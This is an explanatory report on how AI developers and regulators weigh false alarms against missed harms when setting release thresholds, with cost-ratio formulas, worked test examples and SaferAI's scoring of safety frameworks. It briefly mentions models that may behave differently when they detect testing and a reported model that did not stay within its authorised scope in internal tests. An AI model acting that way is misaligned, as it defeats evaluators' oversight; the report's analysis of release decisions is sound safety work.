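# Weighing false alarms against missed harms when setting AI release thresholds

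## The two errors in an AI release decision

In a release decision, an AI developer chooses who may use a new model and on what terms, sometimes under a regulator's rules. The developer can release the model in full, by selling access to anyone or by publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for download. It can restrict access to a vetted group. It can first add safeguards, such as filters that block requests about weapons. Or it can hold the model back until the developer has better safeguards or evidence. Developers combine these options, and a model may go to a vetted group first and to everybody later.

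Most of the debate concerns large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act on their own against human intentions. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every member's safety policy covers at least two of these domains.

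Before release, testers run the model through benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts with scored answers) and red-team exercises, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Analysts also build threat models, which trace the steps from a model's help to an actual attack. These methods cannot settle whether the model is dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no harmful outputs should change our beliefs about a model. Suppose the test has 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and the model produces harmful output on either 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200. If no prompt produces harmful output, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise about fourteenfold. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result is 0.77 times as likely from the riskier model as from the safer one, which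 is very weak evidence. These calculations assume roughly independent trials, and they may be less reliable still if the model can tell that it is being tested. A test result also only shifts the odds from their starting point, the *base rate*, which is the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone knows the test result.

### Four possible outcomes

Testing gives the developer only a probability that the model is dangerous, so the developer will sometimes make the wrong decision. A simple version of the decision has two options, release or restrict (which includes limited access, delay and withholding), and two possible conditions for the model, acceptable or dangerous.

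| | The model is acceptable | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Correct release | Missed harm |
| **Restrict** | False alarm | Correct restriction |

A *false alarm* means restricting, delaying or withholding a model whose release would have been acceptable. A *missed harm* means releasing a model dangerous enough to warrant restriction. Both errors depend on the model itself, not on how events turn out, so a developer that releases a dangerous model has made an error even if no attack occurs in the first year. False alarms are harder to see because nobody observes what a withheld model would have done in public use, while a missed harm can come to light in an attack or an accident.

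Grouping several options into two rows hides differences between them. Limited access forgoes less benefit than a full hold if the model turns out to be acceptable, but it protects less if the model turns out to be dangerous. A fuller analysis therefore assesses the losses from each option separately.

Statisticians call a false alarm a false positive and a missed harm a false negative when the hypothesis being tested is "this model is dangerous". If the hypothesis is "this model is safe", the names swap, so two people can agree that false positives are the greater worry but mean opposite errors.

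The *cost ratio*, R, is the damage done by one missed harm divided by the damage done by one false alarm. A regulator who thinks that releasing a dangerous model would do fifty times as much damage as needlessly restricting an acceptable one has an R of 50. R determines the *cut-off probability*, p*. If the probability that a model is dangerous is above p*, restricting it does less damage, on average, than releasing it. Comparing the average damage from each choice gives a short formula for p*, which falls as R rises.

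### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Developers and legislators usually specify a threshold rather than R or p*. A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, above which somebody must take further safety measures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and give each a different role.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an initial filter to choose models for closer scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a compute limit can overlook small models with harmful capabilities and overload evaluators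 with large, benign ones. If used to decide releases, such a limit would therefore miss harms from small models and raise false alarms about large ones.

A *capability threshold* is a level of model capability that triggers safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Koessler and colleagues argue that capability thresholds should be the main trigger for further safety measures, including pausing. Developers already rely on them more than on any other kind of threshold, but use them in different ways. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), reaching a threshold in Meta's 2025 framework led to "do not release" or "stop development", while Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks of that year tied thresholds to graduated safety and security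 standards.

Capability is only a proxy for danger, which also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and gave little attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set that way can be too strict and so regularly produce false alarms.

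A *risk threshold* states the limit directly, as a likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the ideal basis for deciding when a model needs more safeguards, but too immature to be relied on for that yet. AI has little incident data, so risk estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, by defining the acceptable risk, mapping the pathways from capabilities to harm, finding the capability level at which risk would pass the limit, and making that level the capability threshold. Even then, the risk estimate should inform the choice of threshold without determining it.

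Risk thresholds and capability thresholds are both *risk acceptance criteria*, which are rules for when a risk is acceptable. Other criteria can require the best available technology or the consent of the people exposed. Having a criterion for each risk does not provide a rule for the whole model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

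Any such limit also needs a baseline. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to a stated baseline, such as a world in which competitors' models are already available. The choice of baseline can move a model from one column of the table to the other, since a model that looks dangerous on its own may add little to what attackers can already get. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer the marginal measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but they warn that if each company counts its rivals' expected models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual version of this "risk creep", but also notes that a fixed historical baseline could handicap a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards.

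### Three trade-offs in choosing the level

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators in other industries appear to have copied their limits on acceptable risk from elsewhere rather than working them out from first principles. Many use a limit of one in a million per year for the death of an individual, but for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges across industries and countries from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. There may be no industry with benefits comparable to AI's whose limits could be copied. A systematic cost-benefit analysis would then have to settle three trade-offs.

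One question in setting a release threshold is how to weigh harms against benefits. Larger benefits justify a looser threshold, but both have to be measured on the same scale. Maritime regulators borrowed a benefit-to-risk ratio from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a bad measure for AI, because a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

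Regulators also have to decide how much the cost of reducing a risk should count. They can loosen the limit when mitigation is expensive, or set two limits, as many industries do. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two limits, the operator must bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means spending on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

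The remaining trade-off is between false negatives and false positives, and it arises because the estimates of harm, benefit and mitigation cost are all uncertain. A regulator more worried about missed harms sets a stricter limit, which builds in a margin of safety. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should grow with how serious and irreversible the harm is. Dutch nuclear rules, for example, require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. They allow an accident that kills ten people a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and one that kills a hundred a probability of 1 in 10 million per year.

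The cost ratio R applies to this last trade-off, although Koessler and colleagues use a ratio of how often each error should occur, while R compares the errors' costs. Those costs come from the other two trade-offs. The harms count toward the cost of a missed harm, and the lost benefits and needless mitigation count toward the cost of a false alarm.

### Why evidence cannot set the threshold alone

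Better testing may not remove the need for these judgements. Philosophers of science have debated the general form of this question since the mid-twentieth century, under the heading of *inductive risk*, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

The best-known statement of the argument is Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We demand much more confidence about the drug, for ethical reasons. He also wonders what probability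 the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that the seriousness of mistakes matters but denied that scientists should weigh it. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. Whether the batch is safe enough depends on whether a physician will give it to children or a veterinarian will give it to pet monkeys, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" does not specify the use. A single verdict cannot suit both users, and the strictest standard would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let each user apply their own values.

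Rudner anticipated this argument. He said that reporting a probability as p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either, though he conceded that Rudner's objection was among the strongest against his view. On its own, Rudner's reply seems to leave the dispute unresolved.

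Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which is that scientists make value judgements before they have any probability to report. Her main case is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to see whether it caused cancer. Pathologists read the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven experts could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. A pathologist can make dioxin look safer than it may be by calling every borderline growth harmless, or more dangerous by calling every one cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully remove the problem, because liver damage showed which animals had received higher doses. The 1990 reading led Maine to relax its rules.

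AI evaluations have the same weakness. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, who flags borderline outputs as harmful, will measure a higher harm rate for the same model. Someone has therefore already chosen how to treat borderline cases before the person deciding on release receives a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also accepts Rudner's conclusion, though she concedes that critics were right about his argument. She argues that scientific advisers must, for practical reasons, make value judgements when they report to policy makers.

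Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because an evaluator who reports a probability and explains how borderline outputs were scored gives a regulator more information than one who reports only "safe". But even if he was right about science, his reply does not show that a release threshold can be value-free. He left the value judgement to whoever acts on the probability, and a release threshold is a rule for how to act on it.

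### Who bears each error

Douglas points out that in the dioxin case, overly strict regulation hurts industry, while overly weak regulation harms public health. The harm from mistaken AI release decisions is divided in a similar way. If a model helps someone attack a power grid or spread a pathogen, most of the victims will be people who had no say in the release and perhaps never used the model. The developer may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but others will bear most of the loss. Economists call such costs externalities, and Koessler and colleagues apply the term to the public safety risks of frontier AI.

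A false alarm first harms the developer, which loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, and users, who go without the model. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the biological skills that could help someone make a weapon are close to those that speed up drug discovery. A false alarm therefore also harms patients who would have benefited from the restricted model, and they are unlikely ever to find out.

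A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set R lower than the people exposed to a missed harm would. This conflict of interest matters when deciding who should choose R. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies have already taken over society's judgement about how much risk it is willing to withstand. Koessler and colleagues take the milder view that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limits, but that companies should set them where regulators have not. Test results don't reveal the public's R, so a regulator or company has to find it through *elicitation*, a structured way of asking people for judgements and recording them as numbers or ranges.

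## Calculating the threshold from the cost ratio

The cut-off probability p* is the probability of danger at which releasing a model and holding it back have the same expected cost. Expected cost is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. For simplicity, the first calculation assumes that the developer can only release the model in full or hold it back entirely, and that a correct decision costs nothing. The unit of cost is one false alarm, so holding back an acceptable model costs 1 and releasing a dangerous one costs R.

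Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × R. Holding is a mistake only if the model is acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. The two are equal when

p × R = 1 − p

and solving for p gives

**p\* = 1 / (1 + R)**

Four values of R give these cut-offs:

| Cost ratio R | Cut-off probability p* | Hold the model if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds |
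|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1 in 51 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,001 |

A developer who holds back a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous is using an R of 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad. When R is large, p* is close to 1/R, so if two people's values of R differ by a factor of ten, their thresholds will also differ by a factor of about ten.

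### Why correct decisions can cost zero

Holding back a dangerous model has a cost, because its users lose whatever good it would have done. We can still set the cost of each correct decision to zero, because the choice depends only on how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same model. The cost of a missed harm is therefore the cost of releasing a dangerous model minus the cost of holding it, and the cost of a false alarm is the cost of holding an acceptable model minus the cost of releasing it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that although a table of two decisions and two conditions has four costs, the decision depends on them only through a single number, which can be written as R.

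The device can give wrong results, as Elkan shows with a published dataset on bank loans. Its cost table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Suppose a bank makes each of the four possible decisions once. It loses 5 on the default and earns 1 on the good loan, for a net loss of 4. If it made four good loans instead, it would gain 4. The true difference is 8, but the cost table gives a difference of 6 because it counts the profit on a good loan only when the bank forgoes it.

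This mistake doesn't change the bank's lending rule, since R is 5 on either accounting, but it does make the totals wrong. An analyst can therefore set the costs of correct decisions to zero when comparing policies on the same set of models, but not when comparing one year's models with another's if the share of dangerous ones has changed. An analyst can also get R wrong by counting the model's benefits as a gain from a correct release and their loss as a cost of a false alarm. This counts the benefits twice, which makes a false alarm look up to twice as costly as it is and R too low.

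### The rule in medicine and machine learning

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula in 1975 for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation. Treatment brings a net benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a net harm H to one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). Treating a patient corresponds to holding back a model, and B/H corresponds to R.

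Elkan applied the same reasoning to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. A standard classifier is designed to be right as often as possible, so it acts on the more probable category, which means using a cut-off of 50%. Elkan recommends having the classifier estimate a probability and then applying a cut-off calculated from the costs. With that cut-off, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

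Doctors have not widely adopted the formula. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the need to put a number on every cost before starting. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the calculated thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use. AI developers have even less agreed-upon information about costs than doctors do, so they will face at least the first difficulty.

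Nixon and colleagues avoid having to state an exact cost ratio by calculating the break-even ratio for a given probability p, which is (1 − p)/p. They describe a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be more than about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues judge that it would not be, so they recommend waiting. A release committee can use the same method if its members agree whether the cost ratio R is above or below the break-even value.

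### What a test result changes

Suppose that 5% of the models submitted for release are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of acceptable ones. These figures are only illustrative. Out of 1,000 models, the test would give these results:

| | Dangerous | Acceptable | Total | Probability that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 45 | 190 | 235 | 19.1% |
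| **Cleared** | 5 | 760 | 765 | 0.65% |
| **All models** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to only 19.1%, because acceptable models are so much more common that they make up most of those flagged. A clear result lowers the probability to 0.65%.

The break-even ratio for a flagged model is 190/45, or about 4.2. If R is lower, the developer should release even flagged models. The break-even ratio for a cleared model is 760/5, or 152. If R is higher, the developer should hold even cleared models. The test therefore changes the decision only when R is between about 4.2 and 152.

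At R = 50, following the test on 1,000 models produces 5 missed harms, costing 250, and 190 false alarms, costing 190. The total is 440, or 0.44 per decision, compared with 0.95 for holding every model and 2.5 for releasing every model. The table gives the same comparison for other values of R, with costs in false alarms per decision.

| R | Always release | Follow the test | Always hold | Cheapest policy |
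|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.95 | Always release |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.95 | Follow the test |
| 50 | 2.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | Follow the test |
| 1,000 | 50.00 | 5.19 | 0.95 | Always hold |

At R = 50, the best policy without the test is to hold every model. Using the test instead saves an average of 0.51 times the cost of a false alarm per decision, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that. At R = 1,000, a developer who followed the test would do more than five times as much damage, on average, as one who held every model. With R that high, a developer needs a test that misses far fewer dangerous models before it can release anything.

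The base rate limits the use of a test in the same way. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs in the probability of disease for a doctor who could order a test. The doctor should leave the patient untreated below the lower cut-off, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. For the model test at R = 50, the equivalent limits are base rates of about 0.4% and 13.8%, if the test costs nothing. A developer who thinks the base rate might be 2% or 10% can therefore follow the test result without determining which is right.

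The developer does need a base rate for the models up for release, and the sample used to check the test may not provide one. Suppose evaluators try the test on 50 dangerous and 50 acceptable models. It flags 45 of the dangerous models and 10 of the acceptable ones, so 82% of the flagged models are dangerous. Among real candidates for release, the figure is still 19.1%. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. It assumes that only the proportions of dangerous and acceptable models have changed, and that the test flags the same share of each group as it did in the sample.

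### Adding restricted release

Suppose R = 50 and the developer can also restrict the release to a vetted group. This option costs 0.2 if the model is acceptable and 10 if it is dangerous.

| | Cost if acceptable | Cost if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Full release** | 0 | 50 |
| **Restricted release** | 0.2 | 10 |
| **Hold** | 1 | 0 |

Full and restricted release have the same expected cost when 50p = 0.2(1 − p) + 10p, which gives p = 0.5%. Restricted release and holding have the same expected cost when 0.2(1 − p) + 10p = 1 − p, which gives p = 7.4%. The developer should release in full when p is below 0.5%, restrict access when it is between 0.5% and 7.4%, and hold when it is above 7.4%.

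With the extra option, the developer should release a cleared model only to the vetted group, because its 0.65% probability of being dangerous is above the 0.5% cut-off. With two options, the same probability was well below the 2.0% cut-off and led to full release. The developer should still withhold flagged models, whose probability is 19.1%. This policy has a cost of 0.39 per decision, compared with 0.44 when the developer released cleared models in full. Without the test, every model would have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and restricted release for all of them would have a cost of 0.69 per decision.

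An intermediate option has the lowest expected cost over some range of probabilities only if its share of the cost of a false alarm and its share of the cost of a missed harm add up to less than 100%. Restricted release meets this condition in the example, with 20% of the cost of a false alarm (0.2 out of 1) and 20% of the cost of a missed harm (10 out of 50). If vetting were so loose that 85% of the harm got through, the shares would add up to 105%, and the developer would do better to choose between full release and holding. More options mean more cut-offs, and *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) notes that a decision-maker with a set of graded actions might use two or three cut-offs at once.

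### Choosing the cut-off on a test score

Many tests produce a score, such as the share of questions about making weapons that a model answers correctly, and testers have to choose the score above which they flag a model. A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the acceptable ones. Medical researchers faced the same choice with blood tests and scans, and McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) proposed using decision theory to choose the cut-off.

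A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting, for each possible cut-off, the share of dangerous models flagged (vertical axis) against the share of acceptable models flagged (horizontal axis). Cut-offs that flag almost nothing are at the bottom left, and those that flag almost everything are at the top right. The slope at any point is the gain in detection for each extra percentage point of acceptable models flagged, and it falls as the cut-off flags more models.

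The slope at a given score also equals the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. In an example from Swets and colleagues, an eye pressure reading of 30 is about twice as probable in an eye with glaucoma as in a normal eye, so the slope there is about 2. A reading of 20 is half as probable in an eye with glaucoma as in a normal one, so the slope is 1/2.

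The best cut-off is the score at which releasing and holding cost the same. Write b for the base rate. Before the test, the odds that the model is dangerous are b/(1 − b), and the score multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. The two choices break even when the odds reach 1/R. The slope at the best cut-off is therefore

**slope = (1 − b)/b × 1/R**

Swets and colleagues credit a more general version to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. With a base rate of 5% and an R of 50, the best slope is 19/50, or 0.38, which calls for a lenient cut-off. If R falls to 10, the slope rises to 1.9 and the cut-off should be much stricter. Lowering the base rate to 1% while keeping R at 50 has a similar effect, raising the slope to 1.98.

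The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* shows how much the base rate can change the best cut-off. In its example of screening for a slow-growing cancer, a missed case loses half a year of life and a false positive loses a twentieth of a year, so R is 10. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best slope is 0.90, and the test should detect 80% of cases while wrongly flagging 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the best slope is 9.9, and the test should detect 42% of cases while wrongly flagging 1% of healthy people. Using the first cut-off in the second population would do almost three times as much harm as using the second cut-off, and nearly twice as much as screening nobody.

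In this example p* stays at 9.1% because it depends only on R, while the score that corresponds to a 9.1% probability changes with the share of dangerous models. A regulator can therefore set one p* for a whole industry, but a fixed benchmark score will be too strict or too lenient whenever that share changes. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same point about inductive risk in general, arguing that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without information about base rates.

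When a test has only a few settings, the slope between two of them is enough to choose one. In an illustration from mammography, Swets and colleagues compare a strict setting that finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women with a lenient one that finds 95% and wrongly flags 50%. The lenient setting raises detection by 15 points and false positives by 30, a slope of 0.5. If a model test had these two settings, a developer with a base rate of 5% and an R of 50 should choose the lenient one, since 0.5 is above the required 0.38. At R = 30 the required slope is 0.63, so the strict setting is better.

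### Error counts are not error costs

The model test in the worked example produced 190 false alarms and 5 missed harms, or 38 false alarms for every missed harm. This ratio does not show how many false alarms a developer who follows the test would accept to avoid one missed harm. Following the test minimizes expected loss for any R between 4.2 and 152, so the ratio is compatible with very different values of R. The ratio also depends on how common dangerous models are. At a base rate of 1%, the same test would produce 198 false alarms for each missed harm, with no change in how anyone weighs the two errors.

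At R = 50, a tester should keep loosening the cut-off as long as each additional harm caught adds fewer than 50 false alarms. Koessler and colleagues instead describe the trade-off as a ratio of how often each error should occur. A regulator who tells developers to accept 50 false alarms for each missed harm has therefore not set R at 50. Developers could meet that target with a good test or a bad one, and would have to change their cut-off whenever the base rate moved.

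Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, has a related fault in that it gives both kinds of error the same weight. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers on 100 cases, 20 of them positive, where a missed positive costs nine times as much as a false positive. The first classifier calls everything negative and makes 20 errors, which gives it an accuracy of 80% and a total cost of 180. The second makes 35 errors, but only 5 are missed positives, so its accuracy is 65% and its total cost is 75. In the release example, a developer who released every model would be right 95% of the time, and one who followed the test only 80.5% of the time. At R = 50, releasing every model would cost almost six times as much as following the test.

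### Limits of the formula

The formula needs a probability that is roughly right. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* assumes well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20 of every 100 cases given a probability of 20% turn out to be positive. Nobody can check this for AI release decisions without a record of many models whose true condition is known. Uncertainty about p is less of a problem than bias. Both expected costs change linearly with p, so a developer who thinks 1% and 5% equally likely can use 3%. Adding a margin for caution makes sense if there is reason to think the estimates run low. Otherwise, it would count the seriousness of missed harms twice, since R already includes it.

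The test's detection rate is a likely source of error. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, point out that when a class is rare, estimates of how well a classifier detects it become less certain, even if the whole test set is large. Suppose the 90% figure came from a trial on ten models known to be dangerous, nine of which the test flagged. A test that catches only 70% of dangerous models would flag at least nine of ten about 15% of the time. At R = 50, the developer should hold back even the models the test clears if the true rate is slightly below 70%, so a trial on ten models is too small to justify relying on the test to clear a model.

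R and p must also refer to the same thing. Here "dangerous" describes the model, and some dangerous models will never contribute to an attack, so the cost of a missed harm is an average over those that do and those that do not. Suppose an attack would cost as much as 500 false alarms, and one in ten releases of a dangerous model leads to an attack. R is then 50. An analyst who uses this R but also multiplies p by one in ten has discounted twice for the same uncertainty. Releasing an untested model would then seem to cost 0.25 false alarms instead of 2.5, and would look better than holding it.

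Djulbegovic and colleagues found a similar double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. They propose setting a limit on the probability of the event instead of the probability of disease. The limit is the ratio of the harm of treatment to the harm of the event, divided by the fraction of events that treatment prevents. In the AI example, the developer should hold a model if its chance of leading to an attack is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%. This limit is a risk threshold in the sense that regulators use. It doubles to 0.4% if the baseline for marginal risk includes a competitor's model that attackers could use instead, so that holding this one would prevent only half of the attacks.

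Sorting models into acceptable and dangerous hides differences in how dangerous they are. An average R of 50 could mean that nine out of ten dangerous models would each do 10 units of damage and the tenth would do 410. Of the 50 dangerous models in the example, 5 would then be severe. If the 5 dangerous models that the test misses are all mild, following the test costs 0.24 per decision. If they are all severe, it costs 2.24, and holding every model would cost far less, even though the detection rate and R are the same. When harm varies between dangerous models, the developer should compare the expected harm from releasing a model with a given test result against the expected cost of holding it.

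The loss from an error can also vary from case to case in ways known in advance. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one annoys the customer and forgoes a 2% profit. With his figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* likewise lets the trade-off between benefit and harm vary from patient to patient. A model that might help with a pandemic pathogen should also have a different cut-off from one that might help with minor fraud.

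Finally, the formula treats each release separately, but risk accumulates across releases. A cleared model has a 0.65% chance of being dangerous. If developers release 100 such models and the chances are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one is dangerous. This does not change the best policy if the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision, because minimising each loss also minimises the total. But losses might not add up this way if attackers combine several models, or if one disaster is so bad that society cannot recover. A regulator worried about such cases could first limit the total risk and then divide it among the releases. Keeping the chance of any dangerous release among 100 models below 10% would require a cut-off of about 0.1% for each, which corresponds to an R of about 950.

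## Finding the weights implied by developers' current practice

Developers rarely state R, the weight they give missed harms relative to false alarms, but we can partly infer it from their decisions. If a developer holds back a model that has a probability p of being dangerous, its R must be at least (1 − p)/p, because with a lower R, releasing the model would have had a lower expected loss. If it releases the model, its R must be at most (1 − p)/p. Nixon and colleagues use this break-even ratio to reach a decision, while here we use it to infer R from a decision already made.

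Suppose a developer holds back a model it thinks is 5% likely to be dangerous and releases another it thinks is 0.5% likely to be dangerous. Holding back the first implies an R of at least 19, and releasing the second implies an R of at most 199. If the developer later holds back a model at 2%, the range narrows to between 49 and 199.

Close decisions narrow the range for R most, where R is the weight of a missed harm relative to a false alarm. Holding back a model with a 50% chance of harm shows only that R is at least 1, and releasing one with a 0.01% chance shows only that R is at most 9,999. Decisions can also conflict. Releasing a model at 3% implies an R of at most 32, while holding one back at 1% implies an R of at least 99. Either the developer was inconsistent or the two models posed different kinds of harm, so an analyst should compare only decisions about similar harms.

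A developer's choice of a restricted release gives both a lower and an upper bound on R. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a restricted release carries 20% of the loss from a false alarm and 20% of the loss from a missed harm. A developer who chooses it at a p of 2% must have an R above about 12, or it would have released in full, and below about 196, or it would have held. An analyst who counted this decision as a hold would wrongly conclude that R was at least 49.

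### Why real decisions give only loose bounds

An outsider needs to know the probability the developer had in mind, but developers rarely publish it. If a developer held back a model when p was between 1% and 10%, the lower bound on R could be anything from 9 to 99, so the outsider can be sure only that R is at least 9. If it released a model when p was between 0.1% and 1%, the outsider can be sure only that R is at most 999.

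Published test results can also suggest the wrong probability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model reached the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI released it in September 2026 with extra safeguards. Here p should be the probability that the model is dangerous with those safeguards in place. A reader who ignored the safeguards might conclude that OpenAI released a model that was almost certainly dangerous and therefore had an R near zero. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, but an outsider can't infer p from that judgment.

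Developers may also delay a release for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of computing power or a plan to launch the model alongside another product, and R will then look higher than it is. If a government ordered the delay, the decision reflects the government's weights instead. Even a decision made purely on safety grounds reflects only the developer's own R, which may leave out most of the harm to other people.

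The length of a hold matters too, because R compares a missed harm with a particular false alarm. Suppose a developer delays a model for a month at a p of 5%, and a month is long enough to make the model safe. The missed harm must then be at least 19 times as bad as a needless month's delay. If a needless year's delay is twelve times as bad as a needless month's, the missed harm need only be about 1.6 times as bad as the year's delay.

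All these problems affect the best-known recent hold. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. If OpenAI put the probability that the model was dangerous at 50%, the decision implies only that R was at least 1. If it put the probability at 2%, R was at least 49. Shelving the model also did less harm than it might have, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. A developer might shelve an upgrade but release a model that was just as likely to be dangerous and had no substitute.

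### What developers publish about acceptable risk

Inferring developers' weights would be unnecessary if they published a cost ratio or a numerical risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI (2025), is the most detailed check of whether they do. It assesses twelve companies' frameworks, the policies explaining how each company identifies and limits catastrophic risks.

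The assessment used 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher initially scored governance and another scored the other three areas, then two more checked all the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

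| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **17%** |

A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54% overall, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes risk tolerance. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly, and one that ignored its own policy could score well. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

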